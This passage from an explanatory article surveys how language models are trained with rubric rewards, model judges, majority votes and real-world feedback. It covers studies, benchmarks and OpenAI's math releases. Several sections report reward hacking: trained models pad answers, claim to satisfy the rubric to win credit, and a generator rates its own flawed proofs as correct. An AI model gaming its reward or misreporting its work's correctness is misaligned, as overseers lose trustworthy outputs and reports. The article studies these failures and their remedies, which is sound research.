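Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained models this way in medicine and science for *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), using about 20,000 questions in each field, each with its own rubric. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis during the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending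 about 150 units and 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Four smaller criteria cover things like showing the calculation. A model that only applied the formula would miss most of the points that depend on clinical judgement.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the main baseline, the judge marked each response out of ten without a rubric. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, which worked better than the weighted sum. This method beat the baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise.

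Much of the improvement seems to come from the reference answers behind the rubrics. A judge given the reference answer but no rubric came close to the best rubric method. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the HealthBench gain may be specific to that judge. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but doesn't have this problem.

### Robust rubrics and rubric curricula

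A weighted sum lets good performance on minor criteria make up for failure on a major one. A memo that missed the cost comparison but met the other two criteria would still score 0.5. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, mark some criteria as essential and give no credit to a response that fails any of them.

They work on questions about images, where a program can often check part of a response. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model isn't shown the target, which it might copy. A judge model handles the criteria that no program can check. It isn't shown the image, because it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

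This method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score across 15 benchmarks by 4.7 points. Ordinary RLVR on the same data achieved most of that gain, and the method beat it by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three training sets.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fiction against a fixed rubric. Its reward climbed almost to the maximum, but its stories did not consistently win more comparisons with those of the original model. To address this, they have a frozen copy of the original model compare the stories in pairs, and a story's reward under each criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. They also start training with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so with three criteria the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼.

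This training kept improving the model past 1,000 steps, and human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On one fiction benchmark it won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained with the *Rubrics as Rewards* method won 57.5%. The method also raised HealthBench scores by 14.6% and did better there than training with rubrics written for each question. The human preference result is unusually good evidence by the standards of this literature, though the original model had only 4 billion parameters.

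### Who writes the criteria, and do they agree?

The answer to Kambhampati's question about cost depends on the method. Reference-answer methods need little new human work when people have already published the answers, as they had for Ma and colleagues' questions. Motwani and colleagues' method needs no new human annotation, but it requires considerable computation. Comparing every pair among eight stories takes 28 judgements for each criterion, so five criteria would take 140.

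Having experts write a separate rubric for every question is expensive. HealthBench has about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points, so a rubric can penalise a harmful statement as well as reward a useful one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses about 30 criteria per case. Its developers found in a pilot that rubrics with too few criteria missed a case's core content, while rubrics with too many spread the marks over minor details.

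Published descriptions of rubrics usually give the number of criteria but not the hours spent on them. If writing and checking each criterion took five minutes, which is only a guess, HealthBench's criteria would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one clinician. Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write the roughly 150,000 criteria in their medical training set, which would have taken over 12,000 hours at the same rate.

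Experts also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement ranged from 19% on whether an answer hedged appropriately to 30% on whether it asked for missing context. It was about 26% on emergency referrals, where a wrong answer could be dangerous.

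The 22.5% disagreement rate makes agreement look better than it was, because physicians judged that answers met the criteria 77% of the time. Two people who each said yes at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians disagreed less often than that, but were far less consistent than an answer key. These figures also measure only whether physicians agree that an answer meets a criterion, not whether they would have chosen the same criteria.

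A language model can apply such criteria about as consistently as physicians do. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI search summaries, repeated a HealthBench test on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against one another. For criteria like these, writing the rubric now takes more work than applying it. But the physicians' disagreement limits how accurate a model can be shown to be, because nobody has better grades to compare it with.

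### Rubrics written by another model

Gunjal and colleagues compared human-written and model-written rubrics directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
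| Clinician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on reference answer | 35.9% |

When a model had seen a good answer, its rubrics were about as useful for training as the clinicians'. That could save a lot of money, because a clinician can write or approve one good answer faster than a full set of criteria. Rubrics the model wrote without a reference answer did little better than a plain score out of ten that used the reference. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed that baseline, but the gap in the table is only 0.3 points.

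They conclude that expert guidance is crucial. The evidence for this is mixed, because in another comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without a reference answer reached 34.2%, close to the clinicians' 34.8%. A better model may be able to supply more of the missing knowledge itself. The physician-written rubrics used for scoring are also only a proxy for good medical advice, so equal scores don't prove the answers were equally good.

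In one of the paper's examples, a chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and also asks about the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The reference answer says only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. Given this answer, the model produced seven criteria, but only the one about ethanol and benzene comes from it. The model drew the others from the question and its own knowledge. One of them gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers could modify solubility, which carries the apparent misspelling over into the reward.

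Models also seem to be poor at predicting how other models will fail. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included "pitfall" criteria for likely mistakes, but removing them left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They argue that writing useful pitfalls requires anticipating a model's most common or serious errors, which often takes human intuition and expertise. The score was slightly higher without the labels that ranked criteria by importance.

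### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can raise its rubric score in two ways without improving its answers. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion but still be bad in ways the rubric doesn't mention.

The first is ordinary verifier error. In *Checking the Checkers*, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, compared with a panel of stronger models. During medical training with that judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

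*OPD Before RL* (2026) found responses that earned credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Late in one run, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the rubric gave no training signal for those groups.

A better judge doesn't solve the second problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical training run that used a strong judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper attributes this to faults the rubric didn't cover, such as imprecise facts, irrelevant material and excessive length.

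*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. After training, the answers' coverage of required content rose by 5 points, but their appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its original level. The damage appeared only on criteria the researchers had kept out of training, and it recurred in every run at both model sizes. Two judge models from different families, working without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

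The paper attributes the problem to scoring by a weighted sum of the desirable points an answer includes. Adding a paragraph can earn credit and rarely loses any, so an answer that lists every possible diagnosis and test scores well, even if a patient would find it alarming or useless.

These comparisons would be more convincing if the independent judges were physicians. Language models have biases, and the judges without the rubric may have been wrong about some answers. Still, the GPT-5.4 panel contained the same judges in both conditions, so the reversal came from giving them the rubric. Performance on held-out criteria also worsened in the consultation study, which is further evidence that the decline was real.

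An incomplete rubric isn't always this harmful. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which leaving out criteria lowered performance gradually, while reversing their meaning cut the score from 23.4 to 2.9. Omissions probably do the most damage when the model can score higher by doing worse on something the rubric leaves out. For example, if a rubric rewards coverage and has no criterion for length, the model can gain points by writing overlong answers.

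### Repairing the rubric or the score

The simplest remedy is to make the judge show its evidence. To deal with empty claims of correctness, *OPD Before RL* had the judge quote supporting text from the response for each criterion about content, and told it not to give credit for claims alone. This can stop a model from getting credit for work it hasn't done, but it can't catch faults the rubric doesn't mention.

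Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total rubric score rose. One cause is that some aspects have more criteria than others. If eight criteria concern completeness and one concerns clarity, a model gains more by focusing on completeness. Their first remedy compares responses separately on each aspect before combining the results, so that an aspect doesn't gain influence by having more criteria. In chat, science and medicine, this reduced rubric gaming and made improvement more stable.

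*Rubric Dropout* (2026), as *RubricArmor* (2026) describes it, randomly drops some of the rubric's criteria at every training step, so that the model never trains twice against the same rubric. To help detect gaming, it also has the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps. A growing gap between the two scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge. But if both judges use the same incomplete rubric, both can give a bad answer a high score, and randomly dropping criteria doesn't add the missing ones.

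*RubricArmor* therefore tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. Xia and colleagues' second remedy also adds missing criteria. It starts with preferences between whole answers and looks for qualities that would explain them but aren't covered by the rubric. Models trained with the completed rubrics generally gave better answers than models trained on a single reward or a simple combination of several. The method still depends on good preferences, because a fault that doesn't affect them won't produce a new criterion.

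## Language models as judges

Reference answers and rubrics add an expert's knowledge to the reward. Without them, a judge model has only the question, the answer it is grading and what it learned in training. A firm could ask a model to write warehouse memos, have a copy of the same model grade them, and train on the grades. This process adds no new facts about warehouses, so any improvement must come from something other than new facts.

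The copy might recognise a good memo more reliably than it can write one. It might use more computation to check the memo than the writer used to write it, by reading it fifty times or by having two models debate it. With search tools, it could open the firm's files and find that the supplier's contract ends in March, although that information would come from the files. Its training may also have included thousands of documents that people had already marked. Published systems usually combine several of these sources, so it is hard to tell how much the judge contributed.

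### The generation-verification gap

The hope that a model can learn from its own verdicts rests on the generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it formally. Let *J*(*G*) be the average quality of a generator *G*'s answers by the true standard, such as the share that are correct. A judge *V* gives each answer a weight. The reweighted generator *G*ᵥ produces each answer in proportion to its original probability times that weight. Then

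gap(*G*, *V*) = *J*(*G*ᵥ) − *J*(*G*)

In the simplest case, an accepted answer has a weight of 1 and a rejected one 0. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 right ones and 18 wrong ones. The accepted answers are 64% right, so the gap from the original 40% is 24 percentage points.

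For a judge like this and a single question, the gap depends on the solve rate *p*, the true-positive rate *t* and the false-positive rate *f*:

gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often. It is also zero if the model always fails or always succeeds, however good the judge is. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement. In the example, that is 24 points out of a possible 60, or 40%.

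The researchers measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems by sampling 128 answers to each question and having the model judge each answer once. The weakest models had no gap, or a negative one, with nearly every judging method, although they could solve some of the problems. Stronger models could usually improve on their own answers by filtering them, and with some judging methods the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. When one model judged another, a stronger judge widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, so a judge may add less as the generator improves.

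The gap also depends on the task. To check the birth year of a minor composer, a model has to know the year, so checking is no easier than answering. Song and colleagues found that most of their models could not improve themselves on tasks that require recalling information. By contrast, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap on factual questions in experiments that taught models invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts. It also cites work in which models seemed better at generating than at verifying.

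Song and colleagues used base models from 2024 and earlier, so their measurements are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current models. But their results show the need to measure, for each model and task, whether checking is easier than solving.

### Majority vote as the reward

A vote can replace the judge model. The training program treats the most frequent answer from the model being trained as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that, on three test sets, the winning answer was right more often than a single attempt.

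Suppose eight attempts at a problem give 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. Under GRPO, each answer of 12 gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the others gets −1.29. If 12 is right, the update is the same as with an answer key. If 15 is right, training pushes the model away from the correct answer, which it had found twice.

Voting amplifies a model's existing tendency towards a right or wrong answer. Suppose a model always gives either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. A majority vote among nine attempts is right 73% of the time if the model is right 60% of the time, but only 27% of the time if the model is right 40% of the time. Training on votes therefore tends to make the model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and more consistently wrong on the rest.

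In *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a "Coach" model writes mathematics problems, and a "Player" model answers each one several times and learns from a vote among its answers. The researchers keep only problems on which between 20% and 80% of the answers match the winning answer, so that there is some disagreement to learn from. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of 4.9 points across several mathematics benchmarks.

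Li and colleagues call this stage of training data-free, but the Coach's reward depends on whether the Player improves on a fixed evaluation set, which requires an answer key to score. They also prepared the Coach with about 4,000 existing training examples. The process therefore still depends on human answers, though the Coach receives only the change in score. The result also calls for caution because some of Qwen's mathematics models improved even with random rewards.

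Without an answer key, voting rewards only agreement. A model that gave the same answer to every question would win every vote. The signal would disappear even before the model reached that point, because when all the answers in a group match, each has zero advantage.

Song and colleagues saw a similar decline when models repeatedly trained on answers they had judged themselves. The gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's capacity, and the answers became less varied. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that the gap shrinks as a model settles on an answer to each question and its solve rate moves towards 0 or 1. Li and colleagues list collapse and repetitive behaviour among the known failures of data-free training. They add that a model rewarded for stumping another can start posing nonsensical problems.

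### Judges that reason, and scores that average

Unlike a vote, a judge model can examine the steps behind an answer. Song and colleagues found that judging improves when the model writes out its reasoning before giving a mark. Some mid-sized models had no gap when they only labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", but had one when they explained their judgement first. Writing an explanation takes more computation and lets the judge redo a calculation instead of assessing the answer as a whole.

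Most judges then report a single whole number, which discards information. Suppose a judge gives an answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. A standard judge reports the more likely score, 4. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the average instead, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. If the judge gives another answer a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 5, the average is 4.1. The first answer therefore ranks higher, whereas a standard judge would score both answers 4.

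Their full method uses a scale of 20 levels, scores several criteria separately and repeats each judgement. With *C* criteria and *K* repeats, the score is

score = (1/*CK*) Σ P(level) × value(level)

where the sum runs over every criterion, repeat and level. For programming agents, the judge considers whether the work meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected format, and whether the logs and tool outputs are free of signs of failure.

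In one example, two agents tried to speed up a database query without changing its results. Both new queries ran faster, but only one agent had compared its results with the original's on the real database. Over 100 trials, a standard five-point judge gave the attempts equal scores 88 times and preferred the correct one 12 times. With averaging on the 20-level scale, the judge preferred the correct attempt 77 times and the incorrect one 23 times. Breaking the standard judge's ties with a coin toss would have given about 56 correct choices, so averaging extracted extra information. But it also produced 23 wrong choices, while the standard judge had made none.

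Across a larger sample of paired attempts, the 20-level scale raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria raised it to 78.3%, but the judge still chose wrongly in more than one pair in five.

Kwok and colleagues then used the method to choose among several attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench V2, a test of work at a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, picked one. The success rate rose from 83.1% for a single attempt to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the method gained 3.4 of the 9 percentage points available.

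On SWE-bench Verified, whose tests have faults of their own, the judge chose among attempts by three different models. It gained 2.1 of the 8.3 available points and scored 1.4 points above the best of the three models, a difference of 7 tasks out of 500. The method also raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on simulated medical-records tasks from 70.2% to 73.3%. In robotics, the judge correctly identified which of two videos showed more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the same model with standard scoring.

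The same procedure therefore improved results in programming, medicine and robotics without retraining, which is good evidence that it isn't tied to one subject. It is weaker evidence for a universal verifier, because someone has to write criteria for each domain, and all these benchmarks have definite outcomes or human labels that researchers can measure the judge against. The method also ranks candidates without certifying that any of them is correct, so it still returns one if all five attempts are wrong.

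Some of the information also comes from the computer, because an agent's record includes error messages and command results. The better database attempt stood out because the agent had run a comparison. A memo about a second warehouse has no such record.

For training, Kwok and colleagues added the judge's score to the usual reward for a correct answer. The score can separate eight wrong answers that would otherwise all have zero advantage. On a mathematics benchmark, the combined reward led to about 10% less training being needed to reach a given accuracy. This result doesn't show that the judge's score would be safe as the only reward, because the reward still included a check against the answer key, which could offset the judge's mistakes.

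### Proofs in ordinary language

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in words. Lean can't check these proofs, but experts can, and they often find mistakes without knowing the solution in advance. Written proofs are therefore harder to check than Lean's formal proofs but easier to check than the warehouse memo, which makes them a good test of a judge model's limits.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that outcome rewards do not guarantee valid reasoning. Models trained with these rewards also often judged incorrect proofs to be valid, even when the flaws were obvious. They describe this as the lack of a generation-verification gap in ordinary-language proof, and set out to create one through training.

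They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and score it. If the verifier followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

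Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks on a proof that deserved 0 by giving it 0 and inventing a reason. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier", also on expert marks, to check whether the problems listed by the verifier were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself assigned the quality marks, so having experts mark fresh analyses would have been a stronger test.

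The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. The generator had to write a proof and assess it, with the proof counting for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the assessment rates it as worthless and correctly explains why, and nothing if the assessment rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes, but it gets some credit for identifying the ones it can't fix.

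As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and expert marking became slower. The researchers automated marking by having the verifier analyse each proof many times and having the meta-verifier check every problem it reported. A proof received the low score if enough analyses contained a confirmed problem, and a 1 if none did. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

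This works because of a second gap, between finding a mistake and confirming one. It can take many readings to notice that a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, but checking the complaint is much easier once someone has pointed to the line. Spending extra computation on repeated analysis can therefore produce better training labels than a single verdict would.

For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. For every problem it fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 analyses. When it did not fully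 solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs.

These results are strong evidence that a language model can learn to judge informal work well enough for its judgments to be used in training. The model needed no answer key while solving the problems, and nobody had to translate them into Lean. But experts marked the first batches of proofs and analyses, defined what each score meant, and checked the final answers.

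### What is known about OpenAI's "universal verifier"

OpenAI had announced its own result on the 2025 Olympiad a few months earlier. An experimental model solved the same number of problems, writing proofs in ordinary language without tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* summarises an article on GPT-5's development that The Information published soon afterwards. According to this summary, OpenAI was relying increasingly on a "universal verifier" that automatically rates a model's responses, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing, and had used it in its Olympiad model.

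OpenAI's staff have publicly confirmed less than that. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei said progress on "hard-to-verify tasks" had been an early sign that the approach was working. His colleague Noam Brown said the team had prioritised general-purpose techniques and that OpenAI was already using them, or planned to use them, in other systems. He declined to explain in much detail how they worked. When the interviewer suggested that informal verification could now match formal verification, Brown said he would not draw that conclusion.

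Another OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI says in its official description of GPT-5 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which would be true with almost any kind of verifier.

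None of these statements confirms that a judge model supplied the reward. They also don't include how often such a judge was wrong, how many human labels it required or how well it worked on creative writing. The Olympiad result doesn't provide this information either, because three former medallists graded each final proof and agreed on all of them. DeepSeek's published method makes the report more plausible because it reached a similar result with a judge model, but it was designed for mathematical proofs, so it doesn't support the claim about subjective tasks.

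### 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems. It warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. In August, the company published ten results whose arguments a model had generated. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

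OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result.

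About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, as the Argentine news site Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For those results, readers mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the claim. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, partly to repair proofs and correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Scientific American credited experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

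Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but people had had only a day to find problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about those without Lean verification. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven that seemed relevant and only one that was formally verified.

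Poor writing makes the manuscripts harder for humans to check. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their own favourite problems. A judge model that could reliably find a sign error in a research paper would make much of this reading unnecessary. For now, mathematicians are asking for Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

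### Errors the judge shares with the generator

Repeating a judgement helps only if the judge sometimes gets it right. If each analysis of a flawed proof has an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the proof passes all 64 analyses with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. If the judge never recognises that kind of flaw, the proof always passes. In DeepSeek's automated marking, such a proof would receive a perfect score and train the next verifier to accept the same mistake.

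Generators and judges are likely to share blind spots when they learned from similar text, and even more so when one model does both jobs, as in DeepSeek's competition runs. Kwok and colleagues found that averaging 16 repeated judgements raised their judge's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, but that further repeats helped less. They attribute this to biases that recur across judgements on harder examples. Averaging reduces random variation in the scores but not these biases.

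Judges can also mistake a polished answer for a correct one. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ComBench*, where half of the 100 Olympiad-level problems ask for both a proof and a construction, such as a colouring or tiling of a grid. A judge model marks the proof against a rubric, and a program checks the construction. When the researchers read highly scored proofs whose constructions had failed, they often found a hidden gap, such as a claim that a suitable tiling exists without a description precise enough to check. They now reduce a high proof score if the construction fails.

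Kwok and colleagues' judge may have a related weakness. When it scored agents' work in progress, its scores tended to rise from step to step almost as consistently in failed attempts (correlation 0.77) as in successful ones (0.85). Failed attempts did score lower in the paper's example, but the scores may partly reflect how much work the agent appears to have done.

A judge comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first. Kwok and colleagues cancel this bias on average by arranging the candidates in a ring and comparing neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in first place and once in second. There is no equivalent method for removing a preference for confident prose, because the confidence is part of the answer.

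### Kambhampati's objection and the best reply to it

Kambhampati objects that self-criticism can't improve a model unless something else does the correcting. Besides his group's GPT-4 experiments, he could cite the DeepSeek researchers' observation that when their generator wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws.

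DeepSeekMath-V2 is nevertheless evidence that language models can verify some reasoning. After training, its generator could identify real faults in its own proofs, and those assessments helped it improve them. Kwok and colleagues add a smaller piece of evidence. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge without special training, improved on GPT-5.5's average result.

Kambhampati could reply that DeepSeek's verifier learned from expert marks, which fits his view that a model checks well only if its training included corrections of similar mistakes. That explains the early rounds of training better than the last two, when the system marked new and harder proofs without human labels. If its marks were as good as the researchers report, computation extended the experts' judgement to proofs they had never seen. This doesn't affect his claim about guarantees, because an argument can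 pass 64 analyses and still be invalid.

A firm could try the same method on memos, but it would first need experts who agreed on what a score of 1, 0.5 or 0 meant. Even reading a memo 64 times won't reveal a contract date missing from it, so the judge would also need access to the contract and a reason to check it.

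## The world as verifier

An expert or a judge model can approve a memo proposing a new warehouse without noticing that the supplier's contract ends in March. If the firm opens the warehouse and deliveries stop in April, the oversight becomes obvious. An agent could get its correctness signal the same way, by acting and observing the result. The result depends on every relevant fact, including those nobody thought to put in a rubric.

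Actions have consequences in almost every domain, so the world is the most widely applicable candidate for a universal verifier. But the feedback comes after the action, so an agent can learn from its mistakes only if it survives them and can try again.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued for this approach in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think a system that learns from human text and ratings can't go far beyond what people already know, because raters who judge plans in advance may reject an unfamiliar plan that would have worked. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measurements of the world after the agent acts. A health assistant's reward might depend on its user's resting heart rate, and a tutor's on exam results.

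Sutton goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with him and Javed, a former student with whom he founded a company to build such agents. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs.

Some of Kambhampati's own observations also favour trying things out, because doing so exposes faults that reading doesn't. Kambhampati and colleagues note that a language model's plan can look reasonable to a lay reader and still fail in practice because one step interferes with another. They also mention a news story about travel guidebooks, mostly extracted from language models, that disappointed their buyers.

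The approach has worked very well where failure does little harm and the system can easily try again. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing millions of games against itself, learning only from the rules and the final results. A lost game used a little computing time, and the next one started from a fresh board. Programming has a similar advantage. Goebel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) point out that agents that run their code, see it fail and revise it achieve top scores on real-world programming benchmarks.

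In formal planning, the same kind of interaction, with feedback after each step, raised the success rate only from 63.7% to 66.7%. One likely reason is that a failed test shows that the program is wrong and often where, while a planning simulator that accepts a move shows only that the move was legal. A legal move can still make the goal harder or impossible to reach.

### Blocksworld and Sokoban

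In Blocksworld, an agent can undo any action. It can put down a block it has picked up, or unstack one it has stacked. It can always recover from mistakes by putting every block on the table and rebuilding. With five blocks, getting from any arrangement to any other this way takes at most 16 steps.

Sokoban has no such remedy. The player can push a box but can't pull it. To push a box out of a corner, the player would have to stand where the wall is. If the corner isn't one of the target squares, the box will never reach a target and the puzzle is lost, though the player can keep moving around the warehouse indefinitely. Planning researchers call such a position a dead end.

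A box in a corner is easy to spot, but other dead ends are harder to see. Two boxes side by side against a wall can block each other, and the player may not discover the problem until dozens of moves later. The final result then shows that the player failed, but not which push caused the failure.

*On the role of Large Language Models in Planning*, Kambhampati's slides for a 2024 tutorial, calls an environment ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other. He says an agent can "blunder on" in an ergodic environment but can get stuck in a non-ergodic one, and that "Planning is most critical in non-ergodic environments!" According to the outline in Audible's *Reasoning Models and Planning*, he has since discussed the contrast between Blocksworld and Sokoban in a podcast.

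He uses the distinction to explain some reported successes. Several well-known demonstrations of planning by language models used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting an apple in a cabinet. An agent that opens the wrong cabinet can try the next one. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that these demonstrations either set a single subgoal or relied on the domain being ergodic, so they provide little evidence about whether models can plan when mistakes are permanent.

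The distinction also affects how useful it is for a model to have one right answer among several attempts. Suppose a model proposes five plans, and one works while the other four lead to dead ends. An agent with a validator can find the working plan before acting, but an agent without one has to pick a plan and carry it out, with a one in five chance of success. The verifier that raised o1-preview's Sokoban score provided this advantage by checking each plan without moving any real boxes.

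### Ergodic and communicating environments

Mathematicians use "ergodic" in a stricter sense. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

A process is communicating if, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in finite expected time. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) expresses this through the diameter,

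*D* = max over pairs of states *s*, *s′* of [ min over policies of the expected number of steps from *s* to *s′* ]

and a process is communicating if *D* is finite. It is ergodic only if every state is recurrent under every policy, meaning that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever it does.

Blocksworld is communicating but not ergodic in this strict sense, because an agent that keeps picking up and putting down the same block will never visit most of the arrangements. Sokoban is neither. Kambhampati therefore uses "ergodic" to mean roughly what mathematicians mean by "communicating".

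Learning by trial and error depends on the weaker property, because the agent needs a way back from each mistake, even if some foolish policy would never take it. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the formal definition of an ergodic decision process as quite restrictive. They say an agent can converge quickly on the best policy as long as it can leave every bad state and reach the good ones.

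Even when the diameter is finite, recovery can take more time or money than is available. A firm that opens a second warehouse by mistake can usually sell it and return to roughly its old position, but this may take three years and most of its cash, and a firm that goes bankrupt in the meantime can't recover.

### The odds of succeeding before a fatal mistake

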